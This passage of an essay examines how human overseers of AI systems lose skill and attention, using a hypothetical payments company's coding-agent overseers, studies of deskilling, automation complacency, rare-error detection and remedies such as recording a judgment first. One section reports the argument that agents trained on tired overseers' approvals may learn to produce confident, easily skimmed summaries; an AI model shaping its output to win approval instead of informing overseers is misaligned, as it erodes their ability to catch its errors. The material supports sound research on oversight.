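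Neither study settles the matter. The Polish patients were somewhat younger after AI was introduced and included more men, although the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the Polish study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. If they hurried on days without AI, the fall may reflect impatience rather than a loss of skill. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is too imprecise to rule out either a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, or a rise to about 31%.

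A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this finding reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because the doctors may have improved with experience over the study's three years. Sánchez (2026) reviewed AI in diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

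The day the payments company's automated checker fails would be more like an AI-free day in Poland than the last stage in Norway, because the six overseers would have used the checker the day before. Even a temporary loss of skill would let errors through while they readjusted.

### Which skills fade first

Gan and Gan cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which found that when people stop using their skills, they get worse at mental tasks and tasks requiring accuracy faster than at physical ones. Checking code is a mental task that requires accuracy, so it is probably among the skills that fade fastest.

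In 2014, Casner and colleagues reported simulator results suggesting that airline pilots who rely on automation retain their skill at controlling the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires, such as navigating and recalling procedures. An overseer of AI might similarly remember how to use every screen and command but forget what to look for.

Past experience does not seem to preserve skill for long. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also found that pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to their recent flying. Pilots who fly more by hand may differ in other ways, so neither study proves that practice made them better, but a company should not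 assume that a retired engineer with thirty years' experience can check code better than someone with five years' who does it every week.

None of this shows how fast people who check software lose their skills. Gan and Gan only assumed a rate for their examples, so a company would have to measure its own.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

An engineer who stops writing code may need only a refresher, but a recruit who has always had an agent to write it may never have learned how. Most recent experiments with AI are about people learning or practicing a task, so they are more relevant to the recruit.

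*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants could ask an AI assistant for the answers to a series of fraction or reading problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

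| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone without ever having AI | Skipped (AI group, other group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. The repeat experiment used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points. The difference in skipping was also no longer statistically significant.

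How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the repeat, 61% of the AI group mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested to begin with.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. During a 20-minute middle stage, some could buy AI help, which always gave the correct position of one object. All the groups had improved by the final stage, when nobody had help. Their average speed rose by 1.95 correct objects a minute without AI, by 1.66 when help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. The difference between cheap help and no AI was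 significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test, perhaps because 33 of the 82 people who could buy help never did.

Among the 124 people analyzed, the share of time spent thinking before asking predicted who improved, while the number of requests did not. Scores in the middle stage also overstated how well the people who used AI would do alone. A company that judged its overseers by their results with the checker could likewise overestimate how well they would do without it.

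Wu and colleagues also describe the experiment closest to the payments team's work, in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) had people learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) reports that people who handed over the coding learned least. AI users who stayed mentally engaged learned more, though still less than people without AI.

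Such short experiments can show that people learn less when AI does the work, but not that experts lose what they already know. Liu and colleagues ran sessions of about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so the effect could have gone by the next day or could build up over years. Caosun and Aral cite a study in which students who had learned with ChatGPT remembered less 45 days later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, which estimated that those who adopted AI got better homework marks but lower marks in closed-book exams. That study was not randomized, but it suggests that the effect doesn't simply wear off as people get used to AI.

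### Why informed managers may still let skills fade

Warning managers about skill loss may not be enough to prevent it. Caosun and Aral use a mathematical model to show why a manager who foresees the whole decline might still choose it. In their model, skill S moves toward a level set by how much of the work a person does without AI:

yearly change in S = κ × [S̄ × (1 − u) − S]

Here u is the share of the work done with AI, S̄ is the person's full potential, and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Someone who uses AI for half of the work eventually falls to half of their potential. Their output is

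(1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

The first term is what the person produces alone. In the second term, α is what AI adds regardless of who uses it, and β × S is what it adds because the user has good judgment. The term γ × u reduces the benefit as AI use grows, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

Suppose potential is 1, κ is 0.3, and α, β and γ are all 1. A manager who discounts future output by 10% a year would have the worker use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output would immediately rise from 1 to 1.11. As skill faded toward 0.875, output would decline and settle at 0.98, below its starting point. Output would take almost seven years to drop below 1, so a manager who stayed for three years would see only the gain.

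A worker who made this choice freely might still be better off, because the early gains could outweigh the later losses. Caosun and Aral call it an *augmentation trap* when the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than they would have been without AI. This can happen when someone who plans over a shorter period than the worker decides how much AI the worker uses. In one of their examples, a manager planning for three years sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning for ten would choose 14%. The worker's skill settles at 75% of potential under the manager's choice and 86% under their own.

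Beginners can fare much worse. If AI is a good substitute for expertise, they gain most from using it, so they practice least and come to depend on it even more. In one example, workers who start below about a third of their potential lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential. Caosun and Aral conclude that people should learn the fundamentals before they get AI.

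The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that AI doesn't teach its users. It also measures ordinary output, whereas an overseer's unaided skill matters most on the rare days when the checker fails. But the model identifies a conflict that companies can look for. A payments manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's releases has little reason to protect the overseers' skills five years from now.

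If nobody needed to earn, overseers would have no career to protect either. Caosun and Aral allow for workers who value a skill for its own sake, for example because they enjoy understanding things or use the skill in their own projects. These workers prefer to use less AI. Without careers, valuing the skill might be the main reason volunteers stayed in practice, unless an organization required them to.

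### Minimum practice for pilots and reactor operators

Some regulators do require practice. Under the current American rules, which Gan and Gan set out, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the same duties under supervision before returning. Operators must also pass an operating test each year, and their continuing training includes yearly practice in handling specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary.

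An airline pilot may fly passengers only after making at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days. The rule doesn't require practice in navigation or recall of procedures, though the simulator evidence suggests that these fade faster.

A minimum counted by calendar quarter can still allow long gaps in practice. A reactor operator could meet the quarterly minimum with seven shifts in the first week of January and seven in the last week of June, leaving a gap of more than five months. The pilots' rule counts back 90 days from any flight, so it doesn't allow such a gap. An overseer body could set both a quarterly total and a limit on how long anyone goes without practice.

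Encouraging practice without recording it has worked less well. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and normal flights, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA was also poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew manually, so nobody could tell whether its advice had helped.

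Regulators chose these minimums for people who already do the work for a living. A reactor needs operators on shift anyway, so they get much of their practice through their normal work. At a payments company where the agent writes all the code, someone would have to create equivalent shifts for practice.

### Training people who will never do the job for a living

Simulators are the obvious substitute for practice on the job. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. But the trainees were going to work in medicine, where they could keep learning on the job.

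The payments company could build a working copy of its service with invented customers. A recruit would begin by writing small changes without AI, releasing them to the copy and watching what happened to the payments. The recruit would both act and see the result, a combination Bainbridge thought necessary, and could see it sooner than on the job. A double charge that might take days to be noticed in real life could appear within minutes. Trainers could also stage a failure that a working engineer might see once in ten years.

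Later, the recruit would review old changes whose consequences the company already knows. They would decide whether to release each one before seeing what went wrong. They would not get the automated checker until they could do this reliably, and even then they would have to record their own decision before using it. Caosun and Aral suggest similar arrangements for other jobs, such as having junior lawyers draft an analysis before they see the AI's version.

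A simulator cannot teach people to recognize a fault that its designers never imagined. Gan and Gan note that an organization would have to check, task by task, whether its exercises cover the range of cases that routine work used to provide. The simulated service would also fall behind as the agent changed the real one, so trainers would need to keep adding recent work, which takes people who can diagnose faults in it. Caosun and Aral warn that once experienced practitioners have lost their skills, too few will remain to train the next generation. While companies still employ former engineers, they could record the code those engineers fix and how they find and explain the faults.

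Trainers should score false alarms as well as faults caught, and have the trainee explain what the faulty code would do. They could also ask how sure the trainee is of each decision, because an overseer who knows which changes they don't understand can ask for help with those. Trattner recommends scoring these answers with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the person's stated probability of being right and y is 1 if they were right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

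Trattner warns that time on a task does not show that a person was thinking about it, and that opening a source is different from understanding it. Timing people or counting the files they open may therefore be an unreliable way for trainers to score effort.

### Telling retained ability from assisted performance

A trainee who scores 95% with the checker may have learned a lot from it or nothing. Trattner's protocol tests how much the trainee has learned. He designed it for fact-checking, but a company could use code changes in place of claims.

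The researcher first tests everyone without AI and then randomly divides them into four groups for practice:

- One group sees the AI's verdict and explanation before deciding.
- One group sees the evidence and makes an initial decision before getting the same verdict.
- One group practices without AI.
- One group spends the same time on an unrelated activity.

Right after practice, the researcher gives people in the two AI groups new cases, choosing at random which they do with AI and which without. The difference in accuracy shows how much the tool helps at that moment. Trattner calls this difference the *tool-removal cost*, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill.

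One to two weeks later, everyone judges new cases without AI. The difference between the groups' results is the *epistemic transfer effect*, the effect of the earlier practice on people's unaided judgment. The cases should vary in how closely they resemble the practice ones. For the payments team, a close case might be another missing duplicate-payment check, while a distant one might be a refund sent to the wrong account. A trainee who catches only the close cases may only have memorized a pattern.

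Trattner uses an example to show why both comparison groups matter. Suppose having the AI raises accuracy by 20 percentage points right after practice. In a later test without AI, people who practiced with it are right 70% of the time, people who practiced without it are also right 70% of the time, and people who did not practice are right 60% of the time. The AI group has learned something, because it does better than the people who did not practice. But much of its performance with the AI is, in Trattner's phrase, "on loan", because it does no better on its own than the people who practiced without AI.

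A small study can easily find no significant difference because it is imprecise. Trattner asks researchers to decide beforehand what difference is small enough to count as equal, such as 5 percentage points, and to claim equality only if the entire confidence interval falls within that limit. He also recommends longer follow-ups for professionals, because a test after one week cannot show what remains after six months.

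His own example, a study in which 552 American adults checked ten health claims, shows how hard this is to do well. In the test right after practice, people who saw the AI's answer first judged 88.6% of claims correctly with AI and 69.2% without it. But the claims with AI always came before those without it, so tiredness or the extra practice could have affected the difference.

About eight days later, 474 of them judged sixteen new claims without AI. People who had practiced by deciding before they saw the AI's answer did no better than people who had seen the answer first, and possibly did worse. Their odds of being right were 0.79 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). Ten claims are very little practice, but given this result, a company that trains people to decide first should test whether this preserves their skill instead of assuming it does.

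The six overseers are too few for such an experiment, so several companies would have to run it together. If they wanted 80 people in each group at the later test and expected 80% to return, they would have to recruit about 100 per group, or 400 across the four groups. They should use simulated cases, because withholding the checker from real decisions could let errors through.

### A year's practice for the payments team

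The rules and experiments above are enough to draft a practice schedule, but not to show that it would work. The hours in the table are for one overseer who is already trained.

| Practice | How often | Hours a year | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review real changes before seeing the agent's notes or the checker's verdict | Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter | 224 | Number of shifts from the reactor rule; its suitability for code review is an assumption |
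| Write and repair code by hand in the copy of the service | One 8-hour day a month | 96 | Assumption |
| Handle a staged failure with the agent and checker off | Half a day a quarter | 16 | Reactor operators practice abnormal events yearly; the quarterly interval and length are assumptions |
| Take an unaided test on new changes | One 8-hour day a year | 8 | Yearly interval from the reactor rule; length is an assumption |
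| Take follow-up tests after a block of training | Half a day after one to two weeks, and again after six months | 8 | First interval from Trattner; the six months and the lengths are assumptions |

On review shifts, the checker would still run in the background, but the overseer would record a decision and the reasons for it before seeing the checker's verdict. Changes the checker flagged would still be stopped, so the practice would take time without making releases less safe. If each overseer read twenty changes in a shift, which is another assumption, the six would read 3,360 a year, or about 16% of the 20,800 the agent releases.

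Every overseer would work a review shift at least once every 30 days. That limit is an assumption too, stricter than the pilots' 90 days because mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. An overseer who missed the quarterly minimum would do 40 supervised hours before working alone again, as a reactor operator does. One who failed the yearly test would do the same 40 hours and then take a new version of the test. The company would publish the hours completed alongside the unaided scores, to avoid repeating the FAA's mistake of recommending practice without knowing how much took place.

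The total is 352 hours per person. If a working year has 220 eight-hour days, the company would give up a fifth of each overseer's time, equivalent to 1.2 full-time employees across the team. A manager with a three-year horizon would be tempted to cut those hours, so a regulator or someone else whose bonus does not depend on output should set the minimum.

A volunteer giving 352 hours a year would give nearly seven hours a week, nearly four times what the median older American volunteer gives and more than three times the minimum for magistrates in England and Wales. Recruiting more volunteers would not reduce the burden on each, because everyone has to stay in practice. A body that needs this much skill would do better with a small, committed group than a large one whose members each come in once a month.

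The 28 review shifts may be far too many or too few. To find out, a regulator could randomly assign sixty overseers at ten companies to do either 14 or 28 shifts a year, and compare how their unaided scores changed. If the scores of those doing 14 held up just as well, companies could give each overseer back 112 hours a year. Sixty people might be too few to detect a small difference, so the regulator should keep the requirement at 28 shifts until the results are precise enough to justify cutting it.

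## Holding attention when the AI is almost always right

An overseer could complete all 352 hours of practice, know exactly what the duplicate-payment check does, want to protect customers, and still approve the change that removes it. People who have read hundreds of sound changes since the last faulty one miss faults they would spot in a test. Psychologists have found several reasons for this, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

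### Tiredness, trust and low expectations

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments on keeping watch, using a task modeled on wartime radar. People stared at a pointer moving around a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the watch went on, and much of the decline came within the half hour that Bainbridge later warned about. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. AHRQ, a US government agency for health-care research, uses the term more loosely, for clinicians who become less watchful because their AI rarely makes a mistake.

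In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people control a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. The participants had to step in when the system missed a fault. Those whose system was equally reliable throughout noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between higher and lower reliability. People did well when monitoring the engines was their only task.

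Automation complacency looks more like a sensible division of attention that sometimes goes wrong than like laziness. People look where they expect to be needed, so an overseer who also has to answer customers' fault reports will probably check code less closely than one who only reads code. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts become complacent too, and that practice alone does not prevent it.

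Even a rested person with nothing else to do can miss something rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of the targets when few images contain one, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. In some later experiments, people missed about 10% of common targets but 30–40% of rare ones (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

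### What rarity changes

People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them apart from everything else, or because they need stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out which. Each compared how people did when about half of the images contained a target with how they did when 1–30% did, usually 2–5%.

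When targets were rare, people were less ready to report one, and their threshold for doing so was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they could tell targets from everything else, did not change significantly (difference 0.13 standard deviations, interval −0.11 to 0.37).

A higher threshold alone can do a lot of damage. Take an overseer who catches 90% of faulty changes and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, which is a d′ of 2.93. If their threshold rises by one standard deviation of their suspicion, they will catch only 61% of faults and flag 0.4% of sound changes. Their d′ is still 2.93, so more training in what faults look like would not address the cause. (The 1.80 above compares people with one another, so it doesn't convert directly into a drop in detection.)

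The average shift may be smaller than 1.80, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and Caruso and colleagues could analyze fewer than half of the roughly 140 results that qualified. The direction of the shift is much more certain. Serious errors by a good AI would occur in fewer than 1% of cases, and few of the experiments made targets that rare, but shifts were larger when the frequency of targets dropped more.

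Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. Telling people after every image whether they had been right made the problem worse, with a shift about 0.97 standard deviations larger than with no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Summaries after a block of images had no clear effect, but all six of those results came from one publication.

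Without feedback, people can drift the other way. Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that when people classify things one at a time and clear examples become scarce, they start to count milder ones as examples too. An overseer who has seen no dangerous change for months might begin blocking clumsy but harmless code. This drift has not appeared reliably in search tasks. Reviewing code involves both searching and classifying, so a company would have to watch for both problems.

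### One error in a thousand

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes, about two and a half weeks' work, and one is faulty. An overseer who catches 70% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of sound changes will raise about 20 false flags (999 × 0.02) and catch 0.7 faults on average. About 3% of their flags will be right (0.7 ÷ 20.7).

A conscientious person will find this discouraging. They have to stop about 30 changes to catch one fault, and each of the other 29 stops delays a release and wastes a colleague's time. Each time, they also learn that a suspicion of that kind was groundless. They might reasonably raise their threshold until they flag only 0.5% of sound changes. With the same ability to tell faulty changes from sound ones, they would then catch half of the faults.

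| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False flags per 1,000 changes | 20 | 5 |
| Share of faults caught | 70% | 50% |
| Share of flags that are right | 3% | 9% |

This overseer seems to colleagues to have improved, because they interrupt a quarter as often and are nearly three times as likely to be right when they do. But if they read all 20,800 changes in a year, they would catch about 10 of the roughly 21 faulty ones instead of 15.

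The higher threshold avoids 75 false flags for each extra fault it lets through (15 ÷ 0.2), which is a good trade if the fault is a misplaced button and a terrible one if the fault charges thousands of customers twice. Few overseers could work this out from experience, so the company should tell them how many false flags it will accept to catch one more fault of each kind. It should also avoid ranking overseers by the share of their flags that prove right, because that rewards them for using the higher threshold.

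### When the AI is better, and when it fails

If people relax when an AI is reliable, a worse AI might lead to better decisions. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants had enough mathematical ability to interview. He had the applicants' real test scores, so he could check the recruiters' decisions. He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was nearly perfect, right 85% of the time, or right 75% of the time, or no AI at all, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

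The table covers the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for the groups with AI combine the average without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimates of the AI's effect.

| AI | Right decisions | Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 7.08 | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75% | 7.37 | 30 |
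| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Nearly perfect | 85% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI clearly spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They also scored higher when Dell'Acqua accounted for their confidence in each decision, though this difference was barely significant (p was about 0.05). The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of decisions they got right.

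The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort when they work with a better AI. It is usually taken to show that a company may do better with a worse AI, but it gives a company no reason to buy one. Recruiters using the 85% AI were right 74% of the time, and would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply followed it. They overrode its correct recommendations more often than its wrong ones.

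Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that a person who makes the effort always gets the right answer. If the burden of checking equals a tenth of the benefit of a right decision, they stop checking once the AI leaves them more than 90% sure, and some errors they would have caught get through. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among many projects. In this model, a better AI always raises total output if the worker judges its ability accurately, but can lower it if the worker overrates the AI. Telling people how good their AI is should therefore help, provided the information stays accurate.

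*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) describes a trial in which 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it steadily worse. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture on the screen also did not match the sound.

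The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. They resisted much of the bad advice, since they would have scored zero in the last block if they had followed it every time. Half of them gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these first diagnoses did not fall significantly. From the second block on, the physicians would have done better without the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes in the system.

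A real AI would rarely deteriorate so fast or so completely, and the physicians had no patient to examine. A slower decline might be even harder to notice. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests experience helps only partly. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

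### Approving an agent's work

Recruiters and physicians judged one short case at a time, but someone overseeing an AI agent has to judge work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the tests provided, and in two it contained a defect that the tests did not catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

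People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they were usually confident, rating themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Their checking went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realize what it meant.

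In one task, which was close to the payments team's work, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could go wrong with a refund, and looking at the code for longer may not prompt that question.

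Two thirds of the tasks contained a fault, so rarity cannot explain these misses. The participants may not have tried as hard as they would at work, and one said the tasks felt low-stakes. The six beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although both groups were small.

A visible failure seemed to make people alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with failing tests. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people faced that second sequence, so the true difference could easily be smaller.

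Agents also interrupt people to ask permission for individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on code and replaced one request in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

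Anthropic was using these figures to promote an automated check that replaces the requests, and the testers were not risking their own code. People who click through 50 requests may also be less careful to begin with. Even so, 17% is very low for an obvious danger early in a session, so tiredness can only be part of the explanation. Most of the testers had probably stopped considering whether to approve each request.

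### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Part of their case is the familiar point that skills fade without practice, which they extend to skepticism and to following what an agent is doing. They add that developers may make this worse by training agents on people's approvals. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and the next overseer will have even less reason to look closely.

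The evidence for this is strongest within a single session, where the testers' refusals fell from 17% to 5%. For longer periods, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of people using AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and on developers' accounts of how dull it is to supervise agents. Overseers do lose practice, but the colonoscopy studies differ on how much skill they lose as a result. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility that nobody has yet measured.

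They also consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their first three solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants had become better at recognizing defects when they saw them, though they did not check more often. People who often used agents were no better at fixing defects than people who seldom did. Doubts about AI may not protect people from its errors either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave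 extra doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as especially sensitive to it, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

People can probably adapt if they learn what they missed, but they rarely do in ordinary oversight. Nobody reports back on a fault that went live and did no visible harm. The payments company should trace each fault it discovers to the person who approved it and show them what evidence would have exposed it. Confirming every correct approval would not show overseers what they missed, and the low-prevalence research suggests it would make them less ready to flag anything.

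### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies and recommend using several together, but they test none of them. The table shows the main ones alongside results from other studies.

| Remedy | Evidence that it keeps people attentive |
|---|---|
| Record a judgment before seeing the AI's | Tested, with mixed results |
| Require approval before risky actions | Tested; 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command |
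| Group related actions into one review | Usage figures only |
| Do the task without AI at intervals | Tested in a flight simulator; it helped |
| Track how long people spend on reviews | Indirect; people who fixed hidden defects had taken nearly twice as long |
| Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Mitchell and colleagues give no results |
| Ask reviewers what would change their minds | Mitchell and colleagues give no results |
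| Train people to notice when their attention slips | Mitchell and colleagues give no results |

Planted errors are also on the list and have their own research literature, as do changes to what overseers gain from approving work.

Review time is useful mainly as a warning sign that a reviewer may be missing defects. In the coding experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of that difference is the time it takes to find and repair a defect. They also spent more of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed it, so software that measures effort by keystrokes would count careful reading as idleness.

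Many simpler remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes experiments in which researchers made people respond more slowly, had two people search together, or showed half of the image first. None of these improved detection. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, but they also increased false alarms. So did falsely telling people that they had missed targets, though an organization could hardly keep this up without losing their trust.

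Peltier and Becker tried choosing better searchers instead. They tested 141 students on a search in which 10% of displays contained a target. Five measures, including working memory, sustained attention and introversion, together explained more than half of the differences in performance. The best predictor was how well a student did when half the displays contained a target. Students who did better also searched for longer before giving up. An organizer could therefore give applicants a short test with many errors to find and learn something about how they would do when errors are rare. Whether this works for code, or for experienced engineers, is unknown.

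### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to give their own answer before they see the AI's should keep the AI from influencing it, but the evidence is mixed. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that measures like this, which force people to think, can reduce overreliance on AI. The physicians' trial found no such benefit. In its last block, physicians who had to diagnose first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away.

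Schlicker and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the physicians' confidence ratings. As the AI got worse, physicians who diagnosed first became less confident in their first diagnoses, although these were about as accurate as before. They may have believed the 96% figure and taken each disagreement as a sign of their own error. If so, people who record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer form it independently but can still lose confidence in it afterward.

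Someone else can still use the recorded judgments. The physicians' first diagnoses held steady while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong, so a running count of disagreements would have exposed the failure, even though few physicians noticed it. The payments company could keep such a count across all six overseers. It could also send each disagreement to a second engineer who sees neither answer, instead of asking the first to reconsider. This arrangement doesn't depend on overseers trusting themselves over the AI, though the physicians' trial did not test it.

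Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. Volunteers can leave if they dislike such a system, while paid staff may put up with it.

### Fewer and larger approvals

Anthropic's users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. People evidently read the plans, but they may reject one because they wanted something else, so the 39% rate is not evidence that they are good at finding dangerous ones. In the coding experiment, people reviewed complete pieces of work and still missed most of the hidden defects.

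Grouping also changes how rare errors seem. If one change in 1,000 is faulty and the payments team reviews them in batches of ten, about one batch in 100 will contain a fault. That might make overseers more willing to flag a faulty batch, since the low-prevalence effect shrinks as targets become more common. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works when faults seem more common only because changes are grouped. It could help only if overseers spent about ten times as long on a batch as on a single change. If a company used batches to save time, overseers would end up skimming the changes.

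The clearest improvement would be for the agent to stop asking overseers to approve commands that can't do harm, so they have fewer requests to click through before an important one arrives. Someone still has to decide which commands are harmless and review that list as the agent's powers grow.

### Breaks, rotation and handing work back

Breaks can help with the vigilance decrement, but they are unlikely to do much about the other causes of inattention, because an overseer who returns from lunch still knows that the last 400 changes were sound. Rotation might help more if it moves people to a different kind of work. The payments team's overseers review twenty changes in an eight-hour shift, or one every 24 minutes, so they could spend a few minutes on something else after each change. It might be better to review code for half a day and write it for the other half, which would spread the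 team's 28 review days over 56 half-days without adding review time.

Writing code by hand may also make people better at watching the agent afterwards. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used the flight simulator again, and people still missed many of the automatic system's failures. Partway through, the researchers had some participants do the engine task by hand for a short time, then switched the automation back on. Those participants noticed more of its later failures than those whose automation had run without a break.

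This remedy has better experimental support than most others, but nobody knows how long the benefit lasts outside a simulator. If the alertness that follows a visible failure can fade after one correct task, a day of manual work each month may do little for attention in the weeks between, even if it helps maintain skill. The payments company could test this by having each overseer write code by hand for an hour before randomly chosen review sessions, then comparing how many faults they catch in those sessions and in the rest.

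## Testing overseers with planted errors

To run that comparison, the payments company would need to know what share of faults each overseer catches. Real faults are too rare to show this, and the company never learns about some that people miss. It knows where each planted error is, so it can count how many an overseer finds. Planted errors may also keep people attentive by making faults seem more common, but the evidence for this use is weaker.

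### False threats in airport X-rays

Many countries require airports to test their baggage screeners with *threat image projection*. A computer adds a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. In another version, it shows a stored X-ray of a whole bag with a weapon inside, which works only if the screener cannot see the real bag.

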